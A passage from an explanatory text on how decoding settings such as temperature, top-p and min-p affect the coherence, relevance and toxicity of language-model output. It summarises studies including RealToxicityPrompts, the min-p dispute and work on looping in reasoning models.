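The mathematics helps in interpreting such measurements. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled each prompt 100 times and found failures in about 5.5 percent of answers at temperature zero and 7.6 percent at T = 1. If harmful answers had come only from unlucky draws, the rate at temperature zero would have been close to zero. Apart from rounding effects on the server, a failure at temperature zero results from the model's top-ranked tokens, and the temperature cannot be lowered further.

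## Experiments on coherence and relevance

Experiments since 2019 confirm that truncation can make text more coherent. They also show that text can become incoherent when a setting favours probable tokens too strongly, so a low temperature is a poor default for some models. Relevance is harder to control with decoding settings, because an answer can be fluent and highly probable but off topic.

### GPT-2 compared with human writing

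Much of the later work on decoding builds on an experiment in which Holtzman and colleagues compared human text with text that GPT-2, a base model, generated under different decoding methods. They gave the model's 762-million-parameter version the openings of web documents held out from its training and had it write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the tokens of a text. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, so GPT-2 gave the tokens people wrote an average probability of about 8 percent. The researchers also counted the passages that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times. A third score, HUSE, combines the model's probabilities with human ratings of how typical a text seems. It is high when a classifier that uses both cannot tell the model's text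 from human text.

| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Plain sampling, T = 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Plain sampling, T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
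| Top-p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding looped in almost three quarters of its passages. Beam search did better but still looped in more than a quarter. When used to continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Wider beams reduced the looping largely because they made the passages shorter, and with 64 or more beams the model tended to stop straight after the prompt.

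The loops form because each time a phrase repeats, GPT-2 gives another repetition a higher probability. The researchers saw this with the vast majority of phrases they tried. Greedy decoding then can't leave the loop because the repetition ranks first at every step. People, by contrast, tend to leave out what the reader can already guess, so human text rarely stays highly probable for long.

Plain sampling hardly ever looped, but its text was too unpredictable, with a perplexity nearly twice that of human text. Its version of the unicorn story introduced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a puzzling quotation about lunch. One unlikely token makes a strange context for the next, so errors build on each other.

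Top-p at 0.95 was adopted because it had the best HUSE score and came close to human text on the other two measures. But top-k at 640 was nearly as good and looped exactly as often as human text. Top-k at 40 did badly because its text was too predictable, and combining it with a temperature of 0.7, as was common at the time, made it loop eleven times as often. The experiment therefore supports light truncation in general more strongly than it supports choosing top-p over top-k.

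The HUSE scores also depend on an adjustment. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which at first reduced the scores of top-k and top-p almost to zero, although human raters favoured their text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed a tenth of the original distribution back in before scoring.

### The dispute over min-p

Top-p lets in bad tokens when the temperature is high, as in the rainbow example. Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p to prevent this and tested it mainly on Mistral 7B, a small open model. One of their tests was GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. At T = 1, min-p scored 25.9 percent and top-p scored 25.0 percent. At T = 3, min-p scored 24.6 percent, while top-p fell to 0.5 percent.

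The large gain in GPQA score at T = 3 shows that min-p preserved the model's ability to produce an answer that a program could grade. It doesn't show that the model stayed accurate, because GPQA questions have four options and random guessing would score 25 percent. The decline is clearer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without options to guess from. Min-p scored 30.9 percent at T = 1, 18.4 at T = 1.5, 6.2 at T = 2 and zero at T = 3, while top-p had already fallen to 0.7 percent at T = 1.5.

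Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The prompt was always "Write me a creative story?" Fifty-four participants passed the attention checks. They rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for diversity and for quality, which covered coherence and relevance to the prompt. These are the average quality scores with the looser cut-offs:

| Sampler | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
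|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 7.96 | 7.85 | 6.83 |
| Top-p = 0.9 | 7.67 | 7.75 | 7.11 |
| Min-p = 0.05 | 8.02 | 7.98 | 7.57 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p was better than top-p in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the raw scores and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the scores for sampling without truncation, a third of all the data. It had also pooled every condition, including a stricter setting of top-p = 0.1, into one statistical test. That setting was a poor choice for comparison because it is close to greedy decoding, and its quality scores, which were below 6, accounted for much of min-p's advantage in the pooled result.

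Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the looser settings, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers at each temperature, for quality and for diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five. Running many tests makes it more likely that some results are significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, min-p was significantly better only in quality against no truncation at T = 3.

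Another weakness of this first human study was that the software applied temperature after truncation, which largely removed the problem min-p is supposed to solve. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a second study with temperature applied first, full-length stories and fairer values of top-p, and they say it reinforced their findings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p won in that study only in conditions where every sampler did worse than it could at a lower temperature.

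The critics also repeated the mathematics benchmark on a larger scale. They tested nine models, each as a base model and after further training, using 31 temperatures and six cut-offs per truncation method. They then compared the samplers' best scores, giving each sampler the same number of settings to try. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. In a second run with a different prompt format, it outperformed the others for 2 of 12 models.

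The two sides were partly answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the temperature and asked which sampler worked best there. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each sampler at its best temperature, which removes most of the difficulty that min-p addresses. The evidence still supports an advantage for min-p at high temperatures, where even its critics allow that the data "weakly suggest" a benefit, but it doesn't support the claim that min-p gives better text in general. A developer who wants T = 2 to get varied stories may find min-p useful, but one who is free to lower the temperature probably doesn't need it.

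### Later samplers and a controlled test

Researchers have kept proposing truncation rules that hold up better in the heat. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, offer one with no number to set. It keeps every token whose probability is at least

Σᵢ pᵢ²

This sum is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution pick the same token. It is large when one token has most of the probability and small when the probability is spread over many tokens. In the five-token example from the dog reply, the sum is 0.34 at T = 1, so only "sorry" remains. At T = 2, the sum falls to 0.236 and the probability of "so", 0.243, is just high enough for it to be kept too, whereas min-p = 0.2 keeps all five tokens.

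Tan and colleagues tested three models at temperatures from 0.5 to 2 on four sets of reasoning questions and one set of story prompts. They report that accuracy held up across this range with their sampler but declined with others, and that human raters preferred its stories. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a rule with the same aim, based on where the sorted logits drop sharply.

It is unclear whether these proposals make a difference at ordinary temperatures. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) notes that default temperatures are mostly between 0.6 and 1, while the reported gains for min-p and similar methods come from temperatures of 1.5 to 3. La Rosa therefore tested 13 open models at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on questions from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The questions, prompts and grading were the same throughout.

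Without truncation, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they more often failed to give an answer, not because they gave more wrong ones. The share of their outputs that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points. La Rosa had another model label a sample of the texts without telling it their temperature. Of the sampled Llama-3.1-8B outputs that hit the limit, all those at 1.3 were gibberish, and all those at 0.7 were sensible reasoning that had been cut off.

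Truncation helped where this collapse had begun. On the four fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, every method improved accuracy at T = 1.3, and the best method for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. On the six sturdy models, no method beat plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0 by more than chance could explain. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but the study was too small to exclude a gain of up to 9 points.

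Even robust models fail at high enough temperatures. La Rosa tested two of them and Llama-3.1-8B at temperatures up to T = 2, and without truncation all three fell below half their earlier accuracy. Top-p delayed this drop in half the cases, and min-p delayed it further. Top-nσ, which keeps only tokens with logits close to the highest one, prevented it.

Training also affects how well a model tolerates high temperatures. Hermes-3-8B starts from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B and differs only in its later training, yet it lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro while Llama-3.1-8B lost 38. This is a single pair of models, so it doesn't show which part of the training made the difference. The study used only 50 questions per task, and the main set of MMLU-Pro questions was entirely about business. On a second set drawn from all 14 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B again dropped much more than the two other models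 tested.

### Different words, nearly the same score

With good truncation, the choice of sampler seems to matter little for accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, explain why it is so hard to prove one better. Top-k, top-p, min-p and most similar methods remove only the lowest-ranked tokens, so for any two of them, the tokens one keeps at a given step are a subset of those the other keeps.

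This makes it possible to run two samplers side by side on shared random draws:

1. Draw a token using the sampler with the larger set.
2. If the other sampler also keeps that token, both texts receive it and continue together.
3. If not, the stricter sampler draws again from its own set, and from then on the texts develop separately.

Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p = 0.05 with top-p = 0.95 in this way on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The texts had diverged in 73 percent of cases after 256 tokens and in about 94 percent after 1,024, but diverging rarely changed the result. In one mathematics problem, the two solutions split at the ninth token and both reached the right answer. In the eight pairs of samplers for which they also measured accuracy, the scores differed by at most 2.4 points.

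Detecting a one-point gap between samplers would take 8 to 32 answers per question on three common benchmarks, and about 210 per question on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. Many published rankings use far fewer, so a small lead in one paper is weak evidence for switching samplers.

### Loops at low temperature

Lowering the temperature can make reasoning models less coherent, even though La Rosa's results suggest it is a simple way to keep text coherent. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and at low temperatures they often get stuck repeating themselves, much as GPT-2 did.

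In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with 20 answers per problem at each temperature. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and all looped less as the temperature rose. At low temperatures, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 percent of answers, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37 percent. Models also looped more on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its answers to the hardest problems and 13 percent of its answers to the easiest.

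Model size only partly explains looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of cases, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4 percent. If the smaller model had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it could not loop much more than QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning.

They give a simple account of how such an error can cause a loop. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70 percent of the time and restates a known fact 30 percent of the time. The student has learned that a step should come here but can't tell which of five steps is right. The best it can do in training is to spread the 70 percent evenly, giving each step 14 percent:

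- restate the fact: p = 0.30
- each of the n = 5 possible steps: (1 − p)/n = 0.14

Restating the fact is now the student's most likely single move, although it was the less likely move for the teacher. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact every time, and the text makes no progress. The student restates it 30 percent of the time at T = 1 and 48 percent at T = 0.5. Restating is favoured because the probability of the alternatives is split among several moves, just as the probability of refusing was split among seven ways of refusing.

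Raising the temperature gets a student model out of a loop but doesn't teach it the right step. Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the student models' answers stayed longer than the teacher model's. They call temperature "a stopgap" and suggest changing the training instead.

Developers of reasoning models give matching advice. Qwen's *Quickstart*, a guide to the Qwen3 models, recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 when the model is reasoning. It tells users not to use greedy decoding, which can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, especially on complex mathematics. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning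 models in abductive reasoning* (2026), recommended temperatures for such models usually fall between 0.6 and 1.

Penalties are another remedy for repetition. Qwen suggests a presence penalty of up to 2 but warns that high values can occasionally make the model mix languages. Repetition remains a problem in newer models. In the forum post *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel quotes recommended settings for the later Qwen3.6 that include a presence penalty of 1.5 for reasoning tasks the model answers without its usual step-by-step working.

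A developer who can still set the temperature therefore has to avoid gibberish at high temperatures and loops at low ones, and the limits depend on the model. La Rosa's study suggests a simple way to find the highest usable temperature, which is to measure the share of outputs that hit the length limit or lack an answer in the requested form. This share separated fragile models from sturdy ones, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers. It should also catch loops, since a looping model usually runs to the length limit.

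### Fluent text that misses the point

Making text more coherent also makes it somewhat more relevant, because gibberish can't answer a request. Holtzman and colleagues observed that plain sampling produced text almost unrelated to its context. Truncation brought the text closer to the context but did not keep it on topic. When they used a prompt about whales stranded in Australia, top-k sampling immediately produced text about an unrelated event. Even with top-p, their preferred method, the text seemed to confuse whales with birds and went on to discuss birds.

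The experiments on samplers provide little more evidence about relevance. Nguyen and colleagues included it in their quality rating, but they used a single prompt that any story would satisfy. The questions in the mathematics tests leave little doubt about what a relevant answer is. These experiments can show how a setting affects average quality on the chosen tasks, but a bank can't use them to predict how its chatbot will respond when a customer asks for help with a divorce, because nobody tested the chatbot with that request.

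Raising the temperature is a poor way to trade relevance for originality, although temperature is sometimes described as a control for creativity. In a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, temperature correlated only weakly with the novelty of stories and moderately with incoherence. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, cite this study for the usual view that higher temperatures make text more varied but less coherent.

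Some instructions also require an ability that decoding settings can't supply, such as choosing evenly at random. The models Gu and colleagues tested could not pick digits evenly at any temperature. In a more practical test, the researchers told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security guard and choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. If the guard chose evenly, an attacker would succeed 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 trials, each model chose one server so rarely that an attacker who noticed would succeed in 97 to 99.9 percent of attempts. The answers were well formed and on topic, but they did not follow the instruction to choose evenly.

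In the version with digits, changing the prompt worked better than changing the settings. When Gu and colleagues included all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's previous picks in the prompt, its choices became reasonably even, because it then had information that temperature and top-p don't provide.

### Weighting words by relatedness

Decoding can use such information if someone adds it to the score. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, did this for small talk. Their system raised the score of words related to what the other person had just said:

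score(w) = log P(w | conversation so far) + λ × similarity(w, last message)

The similarity comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together. λ sets how much the similarity counts. After a complaint about a barking dog, the extra term would favour "barking", "dog" and "puppy". Unlike temperature, this term can move a less probable word above a more probable one.

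But a reply can be full of related words and still not be an answer. "Dogs bark and my dog is a barking dog" would score very well. A large λ pushes the text towards this kind of repetition and makes it less grammatical and less sensible. When people chatted with the different versions and rated them, reducing repetition improved the ratings considerably, while increasing relatedness helped little. The model was small by present standards and predates chatbots that follow instructions, but the similarity score would have the same weakness with any model, because it compares words and doesn't measure whether the reply gives the other person what they wanted.

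### Classifier-free guidance

A better measure of relevance is how much the prompt itself changes the model's prediction. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took a method from image generation that uses this difference. The model runs twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and decoding exaggerates the change:

log p′(w) = log p(w | text) + γ × [log p(w | prompt, text) − log p(w | text)]

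The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary sampling with the prompt. Raising γ above 1 further increases the probability of tokens that the prompt made more likely and lowers the probability of tokens that were likely even without the prompt.

The reply about the airline shows how this can help. Suppose the text so far is "I am sorry about the". With the prompt about the dog, a weak model gives "delay" a probability of 0.30 and "barking" 0.25. Without the prompt, it gives "delay" 0.20, because many apologies concern delays, and "barking" 0.01. The prompt therefore makes "delay" 1.5 times as likely and "barking" 25 times as likely. With γ = 1.5, "barking" becomes 3.4 times as probable as "delay".

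Llama 7B with guidance outscored PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Across a range of tasks, guidance improved performance about as much as doubling the model's size. In a human evaluation of the assistant GPT4All on difficult prompts, evaluators preferred the version with guidance 75 percent of the time.

The second pass roughly doubles the computation per token, which offsets much of the gain. Compared with a model of twice the size, guidance saves memory but not much computation. It also needs the model's probabilities with and without the prompt, which users of a closed service usually can't get.

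Stronger attention to the prompt helps only if the prompt is a good one. If the user asks for a threatening letter, the request makes threatening tokens more likely, and γ above 1 favours them. A developer can instead apply the guidance to the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's task, rather than to the user's message. This gives more weight to an instruction such as "discuss only banking", but the model still has to determine which requests the instruction covers.

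### Keeping a chatbot to its subject

Chat models are hard to keep on topic partly because they are trained to be helpful. If a customer asks the banking chatbot for a poem about autumn, a poem would answer the request but be off topic for the bank. If a poem is already the model's most likely response, a low temperature makes the model more likely to write it.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) used training data to keep chatbots on topic. Their dataset, *CantTalkAboutThis*, consists of artificial conversations in which the user sometimes tries to lead the chatbot away from its assigned subject and the chatbot steers back. These distractions often follow naturally from the conversation, as a real customer's might. Models trained on this dataset kept to their subject better than general-purpose models did, including GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest. The comparison used models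 from 2024, and current ones may well need less help staying on topic.

Training made on-topic text the more probable continuation. But the training depends on examples, and artificial distractions can't cover everything customers will think of.

The other approach is to use a separate check. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built detectors that read the system prompt together with the user's message and judge whether the message belongs to the chatbot's task. A developer often needs such a detector before launch, when there are no real conversations to learn from, so the researchers had a language model generate the training examples. Because the detector compares the message with the instructions, one detector can serve both a bank and a cookery site without a list of forbidden subjects for each. It performed better than simpler rules and also caught some attempts at misuse, which are usually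 off topic too.

Like a safety filter, a detector of this kind can block acceptable requests or allow ones it should block. If it is too strict, it rejects a question about a joint account because the customer mentions a divorce. Since it checks only the request, it would also allow a relevant question about whales but fail to detect that the answer was about birds.

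## Experiments on toxic text: sampling settings and banned words

The effect of decoding on harmful text is clearest in base models, because no safety training has changed their probabilities. In experiments on these models, temperature and truncation affect how often the text is toxic or demeaning, but two studies from 2022 found effects in opposite directions. Banning offensive words helps only a little. Much of the evidence relies on automatic scores that make systematic mistakes.

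### Toxic text from harmless prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, which became a standard test. They collected sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and scored each one for toxicity. Because toxic sentences are rare on the web, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts were toxic, and about 77,000 were not.

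The scores came from Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for moderating online comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and the researchers counted texts scoring 0.5 or more as toxic.

For each prompt, the models wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9. The researchers reported two measures:

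- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25.

Suppose one prompt's continuations have toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and another's have scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5, and the toxicity probability is 50 percent.

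After harmless prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48 percent. The much larger GPT-3 did no better, at 0.52 and 50 percent. After toxic prompts, GPT-2's toxicity probability was 88 percent. Harmless prompts that led to very toxic text often ended with an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of".

A single continuation is much less likely to be toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) ran GPT-2 with the same settings on part of the same prompt set, but generated only one continuation per prompt, and 4.2 percent were toxic. If every prompt carried that risk, 25 continuations would include a toxic one 66 percent of the time. The original study's figure of 48 percent is lower, as expected if some prompts are much riskier than others, although the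 two studies used different samples of prompts.

### What the remedies achieved

Gehman and colleagues also tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. These are the toxicity probabilities:

| Remedy | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% | 33% |
| Banned-word list | 43% | 81% | 27% |
| Learned bias for each token | 39% | 80% | 31% |
| Further training with toxicity labels | 44% | 84% | 26% |
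| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% | 9% |
| Decoding guided by a toxicity classifier | 17% | 49% | 5% |

The two most effective remedies used much more information about toxicity than a word list contains. One trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents with very low toxicity scores. The other used a classifier to steer the model as it generated text. This second method was so slow that the researchers generated only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one.

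When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents, its toxicity probability after harmless prompts rose from 48 to 77 percent. They estimated that 4.3 percent of the documents in GPT-2's original training data were toxic.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, ran the same test on a model trained on C4, a web collection in which only 0.6 percent of documents were toxic. With no prompt, the model's toxicity probability was 16 percent, about half that of GPT-2. After harmless prompts it was 44 percent, only slightly lower than GPT-2's. The cleaner training data may not explain the whole difference between the models, because they also differed in size and design.

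### Changing the temperature and truncation

*RealToxicityPrompts* used a temperature of 1 throughout, so it can't show whether a lower one would have helped. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested GPT-2 Large at T = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. They generated three continuations for each of 1,199 of the most challenging prompts in the set. For 63.9 percent of the prompts, at least one continuation was toxic. The average toxicity score was 0.50, and the average of the highest score for each prompt was 0.59. The low temperature had made the three continuations more alike, but many of them were still toxic. Since the researchers chose difficult prompts, this result doesn't give the rate for ordinary ones.

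Two other studies varied the settings themselves. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts that mention a social group, such as "The man worked as". They measured how often the generated texts had negative sentiment and how often they had negative "regard", meaning that the text portrays the group badly. In *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, Das and Balke (2022) used similar prompts about Black and white people and measured toxicity and negative sentiment.

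| | Dhamala and colleagues | Das and Balke |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2, GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-2 Large, two sizes of GPT-Neo, three sizes of GPT-3 |
| Temperature | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Top-p | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Top-k | 10 to 2,000 | 10 to 110 |
| Beams | Not tested | 2 to 30 |
| Texts per prompt at each setting | 100 | 150 |
| Length of each text | One sentence | 50 tokens |
| Effect of a higher temperature | More negative text | Less toxic and less negative text |

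Dhamala and colleagues found that looser decoding settings made text more varied and also more negative. The correlation between variety and their measures of negativity was above 0.83 for every decoding method. Raising the temperature increased the share of GPT-2 texts with negative regard from 15.6 to 28.1 percent for texts about women and from 26.6 to 32.9 percent for texts about men. The gap shrank from 11 points to about 5, but only because the negative share rose more for women. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that a higher temperature made the model fairer.

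Raising top-p had a similar effect on GPT-Neo. The share of its texts with negative regard rose from 14.2 to 34.9 percent for Christians and from 37.6 to 45.5 percent for atheists. With top-k, GPT-2's share for Asian people ranged from 16.5 to 36.8 percent, depending on k.

Das and Balke reported the opposite for temperature. They used rank correlations, which measure how consistently toxicity changed with temperature but not by how much. A correlation of −1 means that toxicity fell at every step as the temperature rose. For prompts about how people regard a Black person, with top-p fixed at 0.9, the correlation was between −0.67 and −0.92 for five of the six models.

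They found no consistent effect from changing k or the number of beams. But GPT-2's text was more toxic with more than 20 beams than with any sampling setting they tried, although its sentiment scores did not show the same pattern. They attribute the toxicity to beam search looking for the most probable text, which is toxic for some prompts.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies may disagree about top-k mostly because they tested different ranges of k. Das and Balke tried only six values, none above 110, and only on the three models that let them set k. They found no significant correlation, but with so few values, that is weak evidence that k has no effect. Dhamala and colleagues tested values up to 2,000, which let in far more unusual words.

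The disagreement about temperature is harder to resolve because the studies overlap a good deal. Both tested GPT-Neo 1.3B with prompts based on the same templates, and both measured sentiment with VADER, a program that adds up scores for words and adjusts them for context. Das and Balke explain their result by arguing that a higher temperature brings in more neutral words, which take the place of offensive ones. To explain theirs, Dhamala and colleagues counted negative words and found that they became more common as top-p rose.

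A higher temperature could make text more or less harmful, just as a lower temperature can make refusals more or less common. It makes less likely continuations more common, and those may be harmless or demeaning, depending on the prompt. The GPT-Neo figures partly fit this. Texts about Christians started out mostly free of negative regard and got much worse, while texts about atheists were already more negative and changed less. But the texts about atheists also got worse, so this can't be the whole explanation.

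The evidence for a decline in toxicity is also less consistent than its summary suggests. Das and Balke found significant correlations in the opposite direction for two models (0.83 and 0.87) and dismissed them as chance because most models showed a decline. Their table lists a correlation of 0.97 as not significant and one of −0.12 as highly significant, which is hard to understand when each series covers eight settings. They also used only 10 prompts per group and topic.

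Small design choices can reverse a result of this kind. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, compared GPT-2's texts about women and men. When each continuation was 10 tokens long, the texts about men were more toxic at T = 0.6 and those about women were more toxic at T = 1. At T = 1, lengthening the continuations from 10 to 50 tokens raised the toxicity of texts about women from 1.07 to about 1.4 times that of texts about men.

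Recent studies have not settled the question. Many of them test chat models, whose later training makes the effect of decoding harder to isolate:

- *DIF* (2025), a test of implicit bias, found that changing the temperature mainly added noise to the scores, with no clear pattern across models.
- *B-score* (2025) raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1.5 and found that the model still strongly favoured 7 when asked for a random digit.
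- In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the amount of bias in computer code rose and fell irregularly with temperature, and no single temperature was best for all four models.
- *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of stereotypes in Nepal, found that agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as temperature went from 0 to 1. When the models completed texts themselves, the rate of biased completions stayed between 0.740 and 0.751 at every top-p tested.

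The Nepali result suggests that a setting's effect can depend on whether a model is judging a statement or writing one. None of these studies found a temperature or cut-off that reliably removes toxic or biased text. To find the least harmful setting for a particular model, a developer has to test that model on prompts like those its users will send.

### How a banned-word list works

Temperature and truncation treat all words alike, so an obvious next step is to block the offensive ones. The word filter in *RealToxicityPrompts* works like this:

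1. The developer makes a list of swear words, slurs and other offensive words.
2. The software converts each word into the tokens that spell it.
3. At each step, it blocks any token that would complete a listed word by setting that token's logit to minus infinity.

Suppose an angry letter to the neighbour has reached "You are an". The model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.40, "awful" 0.30, "angel" 0.28 and the word fragment "id" 0.02. If "idiot" is banned, "awful" rises to 0.50, "angel" to 0.47 and "id" to 0.03. The most likely next word is now "awful", so the letter will probably still be insulting. The ban removes one insult but doesn't make "angel" any more likely relative to "awful".

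A mild logit bias makes a word rarer without ruling it out. Instead of choosing the biases by hand, Gehman and colleagues learned one for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary from toxic and non-toxic web documents:

zᵢ becomes zᵢ + β × wᵢ

Here wᵢ is higher for tokens typical of non-toxic text, and β, set to 3, controls the strength. This method worked slightly better than the banned-word list when there was a prompt. It lowered the toxicity probability after harmless prompts to 39 percent, compared with 43 percent for the list. But, like any logit bias, it adjusts a token by the same amount whatever the sentence around it.

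### What word lists miss

The threat "if you knock on my door again you will regret it" contains no word that belongs on a list of banned words. Prejudiced statements often contain none either. ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, includes many hateful ones without slurs or swearing. Surana and colleagues quote an example claiming that most members of a group are poor because they don't value education. Banning "poor" or "education" would make no sense, and the statement could easily be rephrased without either word.

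A banned word can also still appear if the model spells it with different tokens. The letter to the neighbour might continue with "id" followed by "iot", which spells "idiot" in two tokens instead of one. If the list contains only the single-token spelling, the software won't block the two-token one. The developer can add that spelling, so that the software blocks "iot" after "id", but the model may then write "idiotic" or "id1ot". Longer words can be split into tokens in many ways.

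Software can avoid the problem of splits by comparing letters instead of tokens. Before accepting a token, it adds the token's letters to the text and checks whether a banned word appears. This is a sensible way to enforce a rule such as "never print this swear word in a children's game", but it doesn't block insults that use other words.

### What word lists block by mistake

The same list also blocks harmless text. For example, Surana and colleagues point out that a ban on "kill" gets in the way of discussing how to kill cancer cells. A ban on insults would also prevent the model from quoting a neighbour's abuse in a formal complaint, which may need the exact words. Stricter bans make such mistakes more common. If the developer bans the fragment "id" to stop the split spelling of "idiot", the model may also be unable to write "idiom" and "idyll".

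Such mistakes affect minorities heavily, because words for minority groups often appear in abuse directed at them. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They argue that a system that avoids a group's name can add to the stigma the group faces.

Slurs themselves are a harder case because some groups have reclaimed words once used against them, and their members can use these words safely with each other. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model should avoid such words because it has no identity of its own, though they accept that some applications may need a different rule. A list of banned words can't implement a rule that depends on who is speaking and why.

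### Errors in toxicity scores

Automatic scores share some of the weaknesses of word lists. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too much on swear words and slurs. When they rated 100 texts by people and 100 by GPT-2 themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 88 percent of the human texts but only 80 percent of GPT-2's. A banned-word list removes the words the detector is most sensitive to, so the small improvement from 48 to 43 percent may overstate how much less hostile the text became.

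Taking the highest of 25 scores also magnifies the effect of occasional errors. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts, it will flag at least one of 25 harmless continuations 22 percent of the time. The toxicity probability of 48 percent after harmless prompts is therefore probably inflated by some prompts for which GPT-2 wrote nothing toxic. Cutting texts off after 20 tokens causes further errors, since the first letters of a harmless word can look like a swear word.

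Welbl and colleagues point out that a score of 0.7 means the detector's confidence that the text is toxic is higher than at 0.5, not that the text is more severe, so a mild swear word can score higher than a carefully worded piece of racism. "Expected maximum toxicity" is thus the detector's average confidence that each prompt's highest-scoring continuation is toxic.

Welbl and colleagues had people rate their models' output, with at least three raters for each text. On average, the ratings confirmed that the methods for reducing toxicity worked. But when those methods were strong, the raters judged that most of the texts that still had high automatic toxicity scores were not toxic. For one model trained on heavily filtered data, 30.2 percent of the flagged texts contained the word "gay".

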